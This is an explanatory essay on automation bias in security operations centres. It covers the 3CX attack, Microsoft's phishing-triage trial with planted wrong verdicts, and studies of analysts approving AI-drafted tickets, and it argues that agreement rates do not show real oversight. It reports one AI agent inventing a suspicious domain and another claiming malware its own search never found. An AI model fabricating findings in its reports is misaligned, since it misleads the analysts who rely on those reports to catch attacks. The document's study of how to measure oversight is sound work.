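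On March 22, 2023, the security company SentinelOne (2023) began to see a spike in behavioral detections of 3CX's app, which are triggered by what a program does when it runs, not by a known malicious file. SentinelOne's product blocked and quarantined the app. That day, a customer asked on 3CX's forum whether anyone else was getting the alerts, and others replied that they were. Techdirt's *3CX Knew Its App Was Being Flagged By AV Platforms* reports that customers started writing exceptions, which tell a detector to ignore a program, because they trusted a signed app from a known company.

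These alerts did come with reasons, some of which the customer listed in the post, including shellcode (a small piece of code that attackers often inject into a running program) and signs that the app was inserting code into the memory of other programs. But legitimate software can behave in similar ways. Fortinet, another security vendor, later tested the compromised installer and found that it set off two alerts in Fortinet's own product. One fired because the app opened a listening port, which the clean version also did, so that alert was a false positive. The other, which Fortinet describes as very rarely wrong, fired when the final stage of the malware tried to connect to the attackers. An analyst who had correctly dismissed the first alert would have had some reason to distrust the second, and an exception covering the whole app could have silenced both.

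3CX's support staff joined the forum discussion on March 28 and told customers to contact SentinelOne, the detector's maker. A customer replied that 3CX should contact SentinelOne itself, so that the two companies could settle the question for everyone. The 3CX representative answered that there were too many antivirus companies to call. Customers were relying on 3CX, as the app's maker, to tell them whether the alert was real.

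The company had done some checking. Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023), a repost of a report by The Register, quotes chief executive Nick Galea as saying that 3CX had run its app through VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus engines. The scan found nothing, so, in his words, "we considered the SentinelOne alert a false positive". He added that such alerts were not unusual for internet telephone apps. The company scanned the app again a few days later and got the same result.

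That scan was weak evidence because it could easily miss new malware. Suppose 3CX had thought there was a 10% chance that the alert was right, and the scan clears 99% of harmless files and 95% of files that contain malware nobody has seen before. By Bayes' rule, a clean scan lowers that chance only to 9.6%. Repeating the scan adds little unless the antivirus companies have learned about the malware in the meantime. To find out whether SentinelOne was right, 3CX needed to examine what the app did when it ran, or ask SentinelOne what it had seen.

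Galea gave another reason in an interview with CyberScoop, saying that 3CX had not acted on the warning at once because it received so many, according to SC Magazine's *Impact of 3CX supply chain attack still examined as company admits gaps*. This fits his account of the scan, since a quick scan is the kind of check a company has time for when most such warnings are wrong.

On March 29, CrowdStrike, SentinelOne and Sophos published warnings that the app was malicious. 3CX confirmed the compromise the next day and told customers to uninstall the app. By then a week had passed since the first alerts. Elastic, also a security vendor, found that the malware was designed to wait about seven days after installation before fetching its next stage. An organization that installed the update on March 22 and took the alert seriously would have had several days to remove the app before that stage arrived.

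Blocking the app also disrupted work. *The 3CX Supply Chain Attack*, a January 2026 marketing article from Palo Alto Networks, quotes a customer who complained that the company's detector had "demolished" its call center, which could not make or receive calls for a day. The company's own researchers needed almost a day to work out why the detector had blocked the app. A SOC analyst with ten minutes and no access to the model could hardly have done better. Overriding the block would have seemed reasonable when the phones were down and no one could explain why the app was blocked.

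The article also claims that organizations that overrode the block "learned painful lessons" and that those that trusted the AI avoided a disaster, but it gives no figures for either group. 3CX, which had an obvious interest in playing down the damage, said that the vast majority of systems with the malicious files were never infected. Kaspersky, which did not make the app, also found that the attackers had sent further malware to only a small subset of customers, and Zetter reports no evidence that they stole any cryptocurrency. Most customers who wrote exceptions probably suffered little harm as a result.

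Nearly all the technical accounts of the attack come from companies that sell detectors, which tend to report that their own product worked. The forum posts are better evidence on timing, because customers wrote them before anyone knew there was an attack.

### What breach cases can prove

The Target and 3CX cases show that people can consider a correct warning and still fail to act, but they don't show how often this happens. A breach investigation can reveal a wrongful override, but when analysts act on a warning in time, there is usually no breach and no news story. Two SOCs could end up with the same headline even if one dismissed 1 of 10 real warnings and the other dismissed 1 of 1,000, which are wrongful override rates of 10% and 0.1%.

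Some wrongful overrides never come to light, because the attacker leaves without doing visible damage or nobody discovers the intrusion. Published cases therefore undercount the correct warnings that analysts dismiss. They also undercount those that analysts act on, so the cases alone cannot show whether the failure is more or less common than they suggest.

Correct dismissals attract even less attention. In the week that the 3CX attack became public, Microsoft's Defender software labelled many links to the video service Zoom as malicious. Euro Security's *Backdoor in 3CX VoIP software* notes that none of these links were malicious, and that the flood of alerts may have led security teams to ignore valid ones. An analyst who assumed that alerts about well-known communication software were false would have been right about Zoom and wrong about 3CX, but a collection of security failures would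 include only the 3CX decision.

Hindsight adds to the problem, because once investigators know which server the thieves used at Target, the alerts about it stand out from the many thousands of others. To judge the dismissal fairly, investigators have to ask whether those alerts would have stood out on November 30 to someone who did not know an attack was under way.

The cases are more useful for testing proposed safeguards, because a single failure shows that a safeguard can fail. Target had round-the-clock monitoring, a working escalation procedure and two products that detected malicious activity on the same server. At 3CX, the alerts included reasons and the company sought a second opinion. These measures failed in both cases, though they may have stopped other attacks that nobody wrote about.

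A SOC could measure how often analysts dismiss correct warnings by mixing simulated attacks into its normal alerts, or by having independent experts re-examine a random sample of closed tickets. Either method would let the SOC check analysts' decisions against answers reached separately, as in the experiment with suspicious logins, but under the pressures of real work.

3CX now has a forum section, *Security / Anti Virus Alerts*, where customers can post warnings about its software. 3CX staff promise to pass them on to the detector's maker and report back. If they also recorded how each warning turned out, 3CX would know how many were correct and how many of those its staff first mistook for false positives.

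## When analysts accept wrong verdicts

Staff at Target and 3CX doubted correct warnings. Analysts can also make the opposite mistake and accept a wrong verdict, as Skitka's students did with a faulty flight aid. The most direct evidence on how often security professionals do this comes from a randomized trial at Microsoft, which Bono (2025) describes in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*. The trial tested one of the company's own products, an AI agent that sorts emails employees have reported as possible phishing (messages that try to trick people into, for example, giving away a password).

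### How the trial worked

The agent labels each reported email malicious or not malicious and writes a short justification. Bono recruited 167 security analysts from outside Microsoft and randomly assigned them to three groups. The 56 analysts in the informed group saw the agent's verdicts and justifications, with the emails it had labelled malicious at the front of the queue. The 52 in the control group saw the emails in random order and were told nothing about AI. The other 59 saw the emails in the same order as the informed group but did not know that an agent had sorted them.

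Each analyst judged 25 emails drawn from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Experts had found 11 of the 93 to be malicious. Analysts had plenty of evidence to check the agent against. For every email, they could open a folder with a screenshot, the message's source text, a list of its links, pictures of the pages behind those links and safe copies of any attachments.

The agent had judged all 93 emails correctly, so Bono had to plant mistakes. To make a false clearance, he changed a malicious email's verdict to "not malicious" and attached a justification suited to a harmless email of the same kind. A phishing email that imitated Microsoft 365, for instance, got the justification for a genuine Microsoft 365 message. To make a false accusation, he gave a harmless email a "malicious" verdict and a justification to match. None of these justifications obviously contradicted the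 email it was attached to.

In every queue, the agent had correctly flagged four malicious emails and correctly cleared 19 harmless ones. It had also flagged one harmless email and cleared one malicious one. Bono told the informed analysts that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its other verdicts were correct. Both figures were accurate for the queue they reviewed.

Analysts earned four points for recognizing a malicious email and one for recognizing a harmless one. Their pay depended on how they ranked against the others in accuracy and speed combined. The top 10% received $85, and anyone below the top 30% who had made an honest effort received $35.

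### Results by type of error

In the paper's headline result, analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. That figure assumes the SOC closes, without human review, every email the agent clears. In the trial, however, the informed analysts judged all 25 emails, so the results also show how they treated each kind of verdict.

| Agent's verdict | True answer | Informed analysts who agreed | Control analysts who gave the same answer | *p*-value |
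|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 88% | 82% | 0.367 |
| Malicious | Harmless (planted) | 54% | 48% | 0.568 |
| Not malicious | Harmless | 86% | 65% | 0.009 |
| Not malicious | Malicious (planted) | 46% | 17% | 0.001 |

When the agent wrongly cleared a malicious email, 46% of the informed analysts (about 26 of 56) let it through. In the control group, which had no help, 17% (about 9 of 52) missed the same kind of email. When the agent wrongly flagged a harmless email, the two groups did not differ significantly.

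The informed analysts thus caught 54% of false clearances and 46% of false accusations. They wrongly overrode 14% of correct clearances and 12% of correct accusations. They overrode wrong verdicts much more often than correct ones, so they were adding information of their own. But the control group recognized 83% of the malicious emails that the agent had been made to clear, so the agent's verdict led many analysts to pass attacks they would probably have recognized alone.

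The same trust also prevented mistakes. Without the agent, analysts called 35% of the ordinary harmless emails malicious, and with it they called 14% malicious. For the emails that the agent cleared, *d′*, a standard measure of how well people tell two categories apart, comes to about 1.3 for the control group and 1.2 for the informed group. On average, the informed analysts were therefore nearly as good as the control group at telling harmful emails from harmless ones, and the main difference was that they were more reluctant to call a cleared email malicious, whether or not it was.

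### Accusations and reassurances

An explanation of why an email is malicious gives the analyst something to investigate. In one of Bono's examples, the agent called an email malicious because it contained a fake notice from the document-signing service DocuSign and a link to a domain that did not belong to DocuSign. An analyst can check that claim in a few seconds by opening the list of links. When the agent clears an email, it mostly reports that it found nothing wrong. To refute that, the analyst has to find something the agent missed, without knowing where to look or whether there is anything to find.

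The verdict also affects what the SOC does next. If an analyst agrees that an email is malicious, the SOC has follow-up work to do, such as finding out who else received it, and that work may expose a mistake. The investigation ends once an analyst agrees that an email is harmless, so there is no follow-up work to expose a mistake.

Automation researchers call these two kinds of trust compliance and reliance. Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, describe compliance as doing what an alarm or recommendation calls for, and reliance as taking the absence of an alarm to mean all is well. False alarms reduce compliance, and missed events reduce reliance if people notice them. SOC analysts, like the buyers of their tools, see the false alarms but seldom the missed attacks, so experience will tend to correct their compliance more than their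 reliance.

People can even be reassured when an AI says nothing. In an experiment reported in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives* (2025), an AI withheld some of its predictions about the causes of patients' respiratory failure from clinicians. This partly protected the clinicians from the AI's bad advice, but they missed more conditions and undertreated patients more often than they did without AI. This happened even though they had first had to confirm that they understood the AI was expressing no opinion on the conditions it left out. The paper suggests that the conditions the AI did mention came to mind more easily and therefore seemed more likely.

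The times in the phishing trial fit this account, though not conclusively. The informed analysts averaged 2.8 minutes on each malicious email, compared with 1.9 in the control group, and 1.8 minutes on each harmless one, compared with 2.4. (The paper labels these times as seconds, but they match its totals for the whole queue only if they are minutes.) The difference for harmless emails was not statistically significant. The paper does not report which files people opened, so the informed analysts may have skipped some cleared emails or read all of them a little faster.

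The order of the queue could help explain both findings. The informed group saw the five accused emails first, when everyone was still getting used to the task, and this alone could have made them slower on malicious emails. Only one of the 20 cleared emails that followed was malicious, while the control group had malicious emails scattered through the whole queue. The baggage-screening research suggests that people miss more targets when targets are rare, so some of the 29-point gap in missed emails may come from the order rather than the verdicts. A comparison with the group that had the same order but no verdicts could settle this, but Bono does not report how often its members missed those emails.

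### Did analysts rubber-stamp the accusations?

Bono concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp the agent's malicious verdicts, because the informed group was no more likely than the control group to confirm them and spent longer on malicious emails. The first finding rests on few observations, since each analyst saw only one wrong malicious verdict. About 30 of 56 informed analysts and 25 of 52 control analysts made a mistake on it. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 13 percentage points fewer mistakes in the informed group to 25 points more. A trial of this size could easily have missed an effect even if the agent's wrong verdicts had misled an extra fifth of the analysts.

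The difference between false accusations and false clearances is also less certain than the two *p*-values suggest. False clearances had an effect 23 points larger than false accusations, but if the two results are treated as independent, the interval around that difference runs from about −2 to 48 points, which narrowly includes zero. Seeing the agent's verdict also raised agreement more for correct clearances (21 points) than for correct accusations (6 points). But 82% of the control group's answers already matched the correct accusations, which left less room for an increase.

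The informed analysts rejected 46% of the false accusations, so they were not simply accepting every verdict. The control group judged the same emails correctly only slightly more often, at 52%. Bono made the false accusations from just five harmless emails, which the control group condemned more often than other harmless emails (48% against 35%), so these five probably looked suspicious to begin with. Reviewers who misjudge about half of such cases offer little protection against false accusations, even if they think independently.

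Their independence also led them to overrule correct verdicts. If the agent flagged 1,000 emails and 800 were malicious, informed analysts would, at the trial's rates, correctly clear 92 of the 200 harmless emails but wrongly clear 96 of the malicious ones. The total number of errors would barely change, from 200 to 204, but 96 of them would now be missed attacks instead of false alarms.

### Why it made sense to agree

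Accepting a clearance was sensible for an individual analyst. Of the emails the agent cleared, 95% were harmless. An analyst with no other evidence would earn an average of 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 points by answering "malicious" and 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 points by answering "harmless".

Looking at the email could change the calculation, but only if it turned up strong evidence. Write *p* for the chance that an email is malicious. Under this scoring, "malicious" is the better answer only if

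4*p* > 1 − *p*,

which means that *p* has to exceed 20%. An analyst who starts at 5% needs evidence that is almost five times as common in malicious emails as in harmless ones.

The control group called 83% of the wrongly cleared emails malicious, but also 35% of the correctly cleared ones, so its members were only about 2.4 times as likely to suspect a malicious email as a harmless one. By Bayes' rule, such a suspicion raises the chance that a cleared email is malicious from 5% to 11%. A typical analyst who suspected a cleared email would therefore have been right to agree with the agent anyway, because the email was still probably harmless. Overruling the agent was justified only if the analyst saw an unusually clear sign that the email was malicious or was unusually skilled.

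Multiplying the trial's percentages by the points gives the average score for each way of working.

| Way of working | Points from 5 accused emails | Points from 20 cleared emails | Total, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree with every verdict | 16.0 | 19.0 | 35.0 |
| Informed group's average | 14.5 | 18.5 | 33.0 |
| Control group's average | 13.6 | 15.7 | 29.3 |

An analyst who agreed with every verdict without opening a file would have beaten the informed group's average. That analyst would also have finished in a few minutes instead of 50, and speed counted towards pay.

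The scoring does not explain why the analysts responded more to reassurances. Agreeing with an accusation earned even more points, an average of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, compared with 0.2 for rejecting it. If the analysts had only been trying to maximize their points, they would have confirmed nearly every accusation. They didn't, which is some evidence that accusations prompt analysts to check, although these analysts may not have worked out the average scores.

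### What sensible agreement costs a SOC

An analyst who agrees with every verdict catches none of the agent's mistakes. If every reviewer did this, a SOC that employs them to find those mistakes would have none found, even though each reviewer had made a reasonable choice and scored well.

The conflict arises because mistakes have different consequences for the analyst and the SOC. The trial's scoring treated a missed phishing email as four times as serious as a false alarm. If a miss were 100 times as serious, the threshold for treating an email as malicious would fall from 20% to about 1%. Every cleared email with a 5% chance of being malicious would then deserve a proper investigation. An analyst judged on closed tickets or overall accuracy has no reason to use the lower threshold.

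If the agent clears 1,000 emails, 50 of them wrongly, informed analysts would catch 27 of the 50 and raise 133 false alarms, at the rates in the trial. This review would lose points under the trial's scoring, but it is worthwhile for the SOC if a missed phishing email does more than about five times as much harm as a false alarm. Most SOCs would probably accept that it does.

A more accurate agent makes the conflict worse. Only about 12% of emails in the original set were malicious, compared with 20% in the trial's queues. At 12%, if the agent still caught 80% of malicious emails and 80% of its accusations were still correct, about 97% of the emails it cleared would be harmless. An analyst would then need evidence nearly nine times as common in malicious emails as in harmless ones before disagreeing was worthwhile.

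SOCs could change the incentives by awarding more points for catching a wrongly cleared email. A catch earned four points in the trial's scheme, but it would have to earn more than eight for an average analyst's suspicion of a cleared email to be worth acting on. A SOC can award those points only if it knows which clearances were wrong, which again requires planted cases or expert re-examination. The larger reward would also lead to more false alarms, because some of the additional suspicions analysts act on will be mistaken.

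### Other experiments that recorded decisions

The phishing trial is unusual because it tested professional analysts and included deliberately wrong advice. Other experiments also recorded what people did, but their participants were less experienced or received no deliberately wrong advice.

In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), Tariq, Singh and colleagues gave 58 non-experts a language-model assistant. Thirty-four judged whether emails were phishing, and 24 looked for intrusions in network data. In 28 cases, participants replaced a wrong answer with the assistant's correct one. In eight cases they gave up a correct answer for wrong advice, and in 14 they kept a wrong answer despite correct advice. The assistant did more good than harm, and participants ignored good advice in more cases than they followed bad advice. The paper doesn't say how many people who were right received wrong advice,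 so we can't calculate how often they accepted it.

When the researchers tested the assistants alone, the phishing assistant caught every phishing email but also flagged some harmless ones, while the intrusion assistant raised no false alarms but missed half of the intrusions. Participants abandoned a correct answer three times in the phishing task and five times in the intrusion task, although fewer people did the intrusion task. This is consistent with false reassurances being harder to resist than false alarms, but eight cases are very few, and the intrusion task was also harder.

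In the phishing task, participants were more likely to follow the assistant when it stated a definite verdict, even if that verdict was wrong. Only about half of its replies were definite, and those had nearly five times the odds of persuading the participant. All the wrong verdicts in Microsoft's trial were definite, so the trial cannot show whether analysts would have examined a tentative clearance more closely.

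Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, compared 11 master's students who worked alone with 10 who could use any language model. The clearest difference was on a harmless email, which 18% of the unaided students and 88% of those with a model recognized as harmless. Like the drop in false alarms at Microsoft, this shows that correct reassurance is useful. The students with a model did worse on one hard question about defenses, and several of them chose plausible but wrong answers.

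Pekaric and colleagues conclude that language models can increase automation bias, especially among less resilient people, but their evidence is indirect. They did not plant any wrong advice, so they could not count how often students followed it. Resilience, measured by a questionnaire about recovering from stress, correlated strongly with accuracy among the ten students who had a model (*r* = 0.86). The researchers acknowledge that, with so few people, this correlation could reflect many other differences between the students.

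*Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026), a study in a simulated SOC, offers some evidence on how trust develops over time. It recorded participants' decisions, response times and overrides as they triaged a series of alerts with an AI tool. Some participants came to accept more of the tool's recommendations, spent less time on them and described their decisions as "obvious". Others saw the tool make an early mistake and kept checking and overriding it even after it became more accurate. Participants were also more likely to accept assertive recommendations than hedged ones.

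These results are hard to weigh because the paper gives neither the number of participants nor any statistical tests, and not all participants worked in SOCs. It also states that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, yet it compares people who saw an early error with people who did not. The general pattern is still plausible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that early experiences with a system strongly shape how people use it later. An analyst whose first weeks with an agent go smoothly may be poorly prepared for its first false clearance.

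Under-reliance on AI can be a larger problem than over-reliance. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that both people at the US military academy at West Point and members of the general public rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. Automation bias appeared in 9.0% of cases in one sample and 3.9% in the other. The experiment tested whether people followed wrong information, but not whether they overlooked a problem that the AI had failed to mention. A false clearance has features of both, since the analyst follows a wrong verdict and so misses an attack.

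### What reviews and surveys add

Much of the literature on automation bias in SOCs does not measure anyone's decisions. *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers* (Tilbury and Flowerday, 2024) reviews 48 articles from 599 screened. It concludes from this literature that more automation raises the risk of automation bias, but it gives no rate at which analysts accept wrong verdicts.

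Their main product is a set of guidelines for SOC tools. Among other things, a tool should justify its recommendations, show a confidence level for each one and report its reliability over time. Microsoft's trial applied two of these guidelines by giving the informed group a justification for every verdict and accurate figures for the agent's reliability. Those analysts still missed 46% of the wrongly cleared emails. The trial had no group that saw verdicts without this information, so the guidelines may have helped somewhat. But analysts who are accurately told that 95% of clearances are correct also have a good reason to accept the next one.

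*The Rationality of Automation Bias in Security Operation Centers* (2024), a companion paper by the same researchers, recommends that SOCs appraise how well their automation performs and train analysts to work with it. For *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers* (2025), Tilbury and Flowerday surveyed 720 analysts about how they would like to divide work between people and automation. Analysts preferred tasks to be either entirely human or fully automated and showed little interest in arrangements in between, such as reviewing an agent's verdicts. The survey measured their preferences, not how they actually work.

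The practitioners in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* were also giving opinions when they ranked over-reliance as a greater concern than hallucinations, which are false statements produced by language models. They worried most about attacks that a trusted model might label harmless. One wanted developers to tune models to "tend more towards false positives". The results from Microsoft give this idea some support, because a false positive at least gives the analyst something to investigate. Too much tuning in that direction would bring back the many false alarms that lead analysts to dismiss correct warnings.

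Another possible remedy is to hide the AI's verdict until the reviewer has made a decision. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which tests whether language models rely too much on the assurances of other software, research on people has found that this reduces over-reliance. The control group at Microsoft suggests how accurate those first decisions would be. Among the emails that the agent cleared, analysts who saw no verdict caught 83% of the malicious ones and wrongly judged 35% of the harmless ones malicious, compared with 54% and 14% for analysts who saw the verdict. A SOC would then have to decide what to do each time the analyst and the agent disagreed. At the trial's rates, they would disagree on more than a third of all cleared emails, and the agent would be right in about nine out of ten of those cases.

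## What a human sign-off shows

In the phishing trial, an analyst who agreed with every verdict without opening a file would have scored higher than the average analyst. In a working SOC, that analyst's tickets could look the same as those of someone who had read all the evidence, because a ticket records the verdict, who closed the case and when, but not necessarily what that person examined before closing it.

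### Presence, agreement and scrutiny

A closed ticket can mean that a person was present, agreed with the machine's verdict, or checked the verdict in a way that could have changed it.

Presence means only that someone was shown the case and closed it. This establishes who is accountable for the decision, but not whether the decision was good. Agreement means that the person read the verdict and accepted it, perhaps only because the machine is usually right. Scrutiny means that if the verdict had been wrong, the reviewer would have had a real chance of noticing and reversing it.

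A single approval cannot prove that the reviewer checked the AI's verdict, because a correct verdict is approved whether or not anyone checks it. A well-founded reversal is better evidence, since something in the case must have changed the reviewer's mind. Over many cases, reviewers who check the verdicts will overturn a much larger share of the wrong ones than of the correct ones.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "fictional human oversight" for cases where a reviewer nominally supervises a system but cannot in practice judge it independently. They point out that when reviewers approve most outputs unchanged, the model may be very good or the review may be a formality. Their article offers a framework without new measurements, but two recent field studies show what sign-offs involve in particular SOCs.

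### Right answers without the right reasons

Moosmann and colleagues asked 12 full-time analysts to judge six real cases from their own SOC and to explain each decision in writing. The cases were a few weeks old, so that nobody would remember them. The researchers had confirmed the correct answers from incident records and the SOC's database of machines. The analysts used their normal tools, without AI, and had 30 minutes for all six cases.

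| Case | True answer | Right decisions, out of 12 | Right explanations, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled scan for vulnerabilities | False alarm | 12 | 8 |
| Developers' permitted traffic | False alarm | 11 | 1 |
| Machine contacting an attacker's control server | Real | 9 | 5 |
| Windows connectivity check | False alarm | 9 | 2 |
| Repeated traffic from an unstable wireless connection | False alarm | 9 | 3 |
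| Malicious script | Real | 10 | 4 |

The analysts were clearly telling real alarms from false ones. They decided correctly in 60 of 72 cases, or 83%, whereas calling every alarm false would have scored 67%. If each alarm counts as a verdict of "malicious", their catch rate was 85% (they dismissed 41 of 48 false alarms) and their wrongful override rate was 17% (they dismissed 4 of 24 real ones).

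The analysts' explanations were much less accurate than their decisions. Only 22 of the 57 explanations that accompanied a correct decision (39%) identified what had caused the alarm. (The paper gives 22 as the total, but its breakdown by case adds up to 23.) Analysts got both the decision and the reason right in only 31% of all 72 cases.

In the clearest case, eleven analysts recognized the developers' traffic as harmless, but only one could say that a firewall rule specifically allowed it. Some participants confirmed that they had judged the activity by whether it felt normal. On the real threats, some copied the alert's name into the explanation or wrote that the security software had recognized the file as malicious, which is true of any alert from that software.

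A correct hunch can still count as scrutiny. Experienced people often recognize patterns they cannot put into words, and a hunch that separates real alarms from false ones would sometimes have changed the outcome. But a feeling that something is normal offers little protection against an intruder who imitates normal activity, and it gives a colleague who inherits the case nothing to verify. Moosmann and colleagues add that some analysts may have known the reason but expressed it badly, since they had little practice writing such explanations.

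Neither experience nor confidence reliably predicted who would explain well. One participant with more than ten years in IT gave some of the weakest reasoning, while another with a low opinion of their own SOC skills gave several good explanations. A third was highly confident and finished in 18 minutes without looking at details such as addresses and domains. The three strongest participants had come from IT support, networking and software development, but all three compared several log fields and checked them against the database of machines.

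Twelve people are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. Still, at this SOC, an analyst's seniority or confidence was a poor guide to whether a manager should trust their sign-off. Many participants also complained of missing information that was available in the logs or the database, so access to evidence did not guarantee that they found it in time.

Even the correct answers are open to some doubt. The paper counts the Windows connectivity check as a false alarm but labels it a true one in a footnote, because the machine should never have produced that traffic. If the alarm was true, the nine analysts who dismissed it were wrong, the three who did not were right, and overall accuracy falls from 83% to 75%.

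### 108 tickets drafted by an AI agent

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* describes an AI agent that drafts reports for analysts to sign. Two doctoral researchers worked as tier 1 analysts in a university SOC for 14 months and built the agent around the work they saw there. The agent reads a ticket, searches the SOC's logs, identifies the device and its owner, looks up outside addresses in threat databases, and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommended action. It can only look things up, so a bad run wastes time but doesn't change anything on the network.

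For the last four months, the researchers let analysts whom the SOC's managers considered experienced choose whether to use the agent. The researchers then compared the agent's logs with the reports analysts filed on 108 tickets between April 29 and July 31, 2026. Six analysts used the agent, and three of them handled 100 of the tickets.

The researchers measured how much of each draft survived by scoring its similarity to the filed report. The median score was 96.7%. The score can overstate how much survived, because it ignores word order and because even a report written from scratch reaches about 50% by naming the same machines and addresses. Still, most drafts survived nearly whole, with scores of at least 95% on 59 tickets and below 75% on 28. Analysts filed the agent's text verbatim on 35 tickets, used part of it on 63 and discarded it on 10.

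On 91 of the 108 tickets, analysts sent the agent no message after the opening request. On the other 17, they most often asked for raw evidence or a different format. They also restarted 14 tickets, usually with different instructions.

The reviewers changed the agent's judgments much more often than its prose. They removed its recommended action from 34 tickets and its stated uncertainty from 26. Their verdict matched the agent's on 72 tickets, or 67%. The paper's counts imply the following breakdown.

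| Agent's draft verdict | Analyst closed as benign | Analyst left uncertain | Analyst closed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38 tickets) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40 tickets) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30 tickets) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Analysts accepted all 38 benign verdicts. Of the 36 verdicts they changed, they downgraded 34 and upgraded two. They never added an action that the agent had not recommended. They therefore used their judgment mostly to close cases, and wrongly closing a case can leave an attack uninvestigated.

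The analysts often had good reasons for closing uncertain drafts as benign. Fifteen of the 26 they closed this way came from a single rule, which fires when a machine uses a Cloudflare tunnel, a service that makes a private machine reachable from the internet. Each alert looks odd in isolation, but students at this university commonly set up such tunnels. The analysts knew this, but the agent could not look it up.

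The researchers also examined the seven tickets that analysts changed from malicious to benign. They consider six of them judgment calls, four of which concerned traffic that the firewall had already dropped. The seventh was a clear mistake by the agent. The alert's documentation cited a known piece of malware as an example, and the agent reported that malware as present on the machine, although its own search had found no sign of it.

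### Screenshots and an invented domain

The agent's early drafts described the results of its lookups in words. Analysts would not accept these descriptions even when they were correct, and one insisted on repeating the lookups by hand. In the first four weeks, the analysts used the agent on only three tickets.

On May 28, the researchers added screenshots to the agent's reports. Whenever the agent looked something up, separate software opened the same page and captured an image of it. Median reuse was 96.7% for the remaining 105 tickets, all from after this change, compared with 50.0% for the first three. Analysts kept at least some of the screenshots on 90% of the 105 tickets. By the last four weeks of tracking, 48% of the SOC's tickets went through the agent.

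The researchers acknowledge that three tickets are too few for a meaningful before-and-after comparison of reuse. The growth in use is stronger evidence that the screenshots mattered, but analysts were also getting used to the agent and rewriting its instructions during those months.

The agent ran on a text-only model, which could invent a sentence about a lookup but could not produce an image of the page. A screenshot therefore let an analyst confirm at a glance what the outside service had returned, but not whether the agent had looked up the right thing. In the case of the mistaken malware, the agent really did look up the sample, so a screenshot of that page would have been genuine but irrelevant.

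On another ticket, the agent made up a web domain and reported it as suspicious. The domain fit the pattern described in the alert but appeared neither in the alert nor in any lookup. The analyst discovered this only by asking where the domain had come from. On two other tickets, the agent made an invalid request to one of its tools, and the tool returned a visible error. The invented domain produced no error and looked like a real finding in the draft.

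### Vigilance or thin scrutiny

The researchers take these results as a sign of vigilance. Analysts distrusted the drafts until they could see the evidence, changed verdicts and recommendations they disagreed with, and caught a fabrication that was hard to spot. Analysts could also read a draft carefully and still reuse most of it, because they could tell the agent how to investigate and write its reports, and a draft that follows their own routine leaves them less to correct. Median reuse was 98.2% on the 55 tickets where the agent followed an analyst's own instructions, and 69.8% on the 38 where it followed the original ones.

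The same records could also mean that analysts only glanced at most drafts before filing them. They asked no questions on 84% of tickets and accepted every benign verdict. Many of their edits required little investigation. On 20 tickets, for example, they pasted in nearly the whole draft and changed only the recommendation, which an analyst can do without opening a log. Towards the end, one of the heaviest users said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion" (the researchers' name for the agent).

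The recorded times are weak evidence of how long analysts spent reading the evidence. The median ticket took 11.5 minutes from loading to closing, but this includes the agent's running time and any interruptions. An analyst could have spent most of that time reading or waiting for the draft.

The basic difficulty is that agreement mixes together things that oversight needs to separate. Write *A* for the share of verdicts that reviewers let stand. With *e* again as the machine's error rate, *c* as the catch rate and *w* as the wrongful override rate,

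*A* = (1 − *e*) × (1 − *w*) + *e* × (1 − *c*).

Only *A* is known here, and it is 67% if any change of verdict counts as a reversal. Perfect reviewers would produce that figure if the agent were wrong a third of the time. Reviewers would also produce it if the agent were always right and they wrongly overrode a third of its verdicts, or if they reversed a third of the verdicts at random, whatever the agent's error rate.

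The 38 benign verdicts raise the same problem. The analysts accepted every one, and the tickets would be identical whether all 38 were correct or three were wrong and the analysts missed them. The researchers state that analysts who had already seen the agent's reasoning were not independent judges of its accuracy.

The researchers suggest hiring other analysts to redo some of the tickets. This would help establish how often the agent was wrong, but might reveal little about the reviewers. If the new analysts confirmed all 38 benign verdicts, the reviewers' catch rate for false clearances would remain unknown because there would have been none to catch. The researchers recorded only one invention, which the analyst caught, but one success in one attempt is statistically compatible with a catch rate anywhere from 3% to 100%.

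Planting errors would be a more direct test, and Kasneci and Kasneci list the detection rate for planted errors among their indicators of real oversight. Estimating that rate precisely takes a fair number of errors. If reviewers caught 16 out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate would run from about 56% to 94%.

The setting probably also encouraged caution. The agent was an unofficial research tool that analysts used at their own risk, and its builders worked beside them. The researchers expect that trust may change if a SOC's management formally approves such a system.

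### The agreement rates that vendors advertise

Vendors nevertheless present agreement between analysts and AI as a good sign for oversight. In a 2026 announcement about its automatic triage product, Stellar Cyber reported trials on 138,475 alerts. Its chief technology officer said that the analyst stays in control and that AI and analyst "almost always agree". The announcement gives no figure for how many of the product's mistakes analysts caught.

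A high agreement rate actually limits how many mistakes they can have caught. Reviewers who let a share *A* of verdicts stand have reversed only 1 − *A* of them, so even if every reversal was justified,

*c* ≤ (1 − *A*) / *e*.

If analysts agree with 99% of verdicts and 5% of the verdicts are wrong, they can have caught at most 20% of the errors. If only 0.5% of the verdicts are wrong, analysts with the same agreement rate could have caught all of them. To tell these situations apart, a buyer needs to know the error rate, which can't be determined from the agreement rate.

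Agreement is also easy to reach when nearly all alerts are harmless. If an agent and an analyst each label a random 99% of alerts benign, they will agree on about 98% of all alerts. Researchers usually correct for chance agreement, as the team at the university SOC did when it checked whether its two coders had labelled the tickets consistently.

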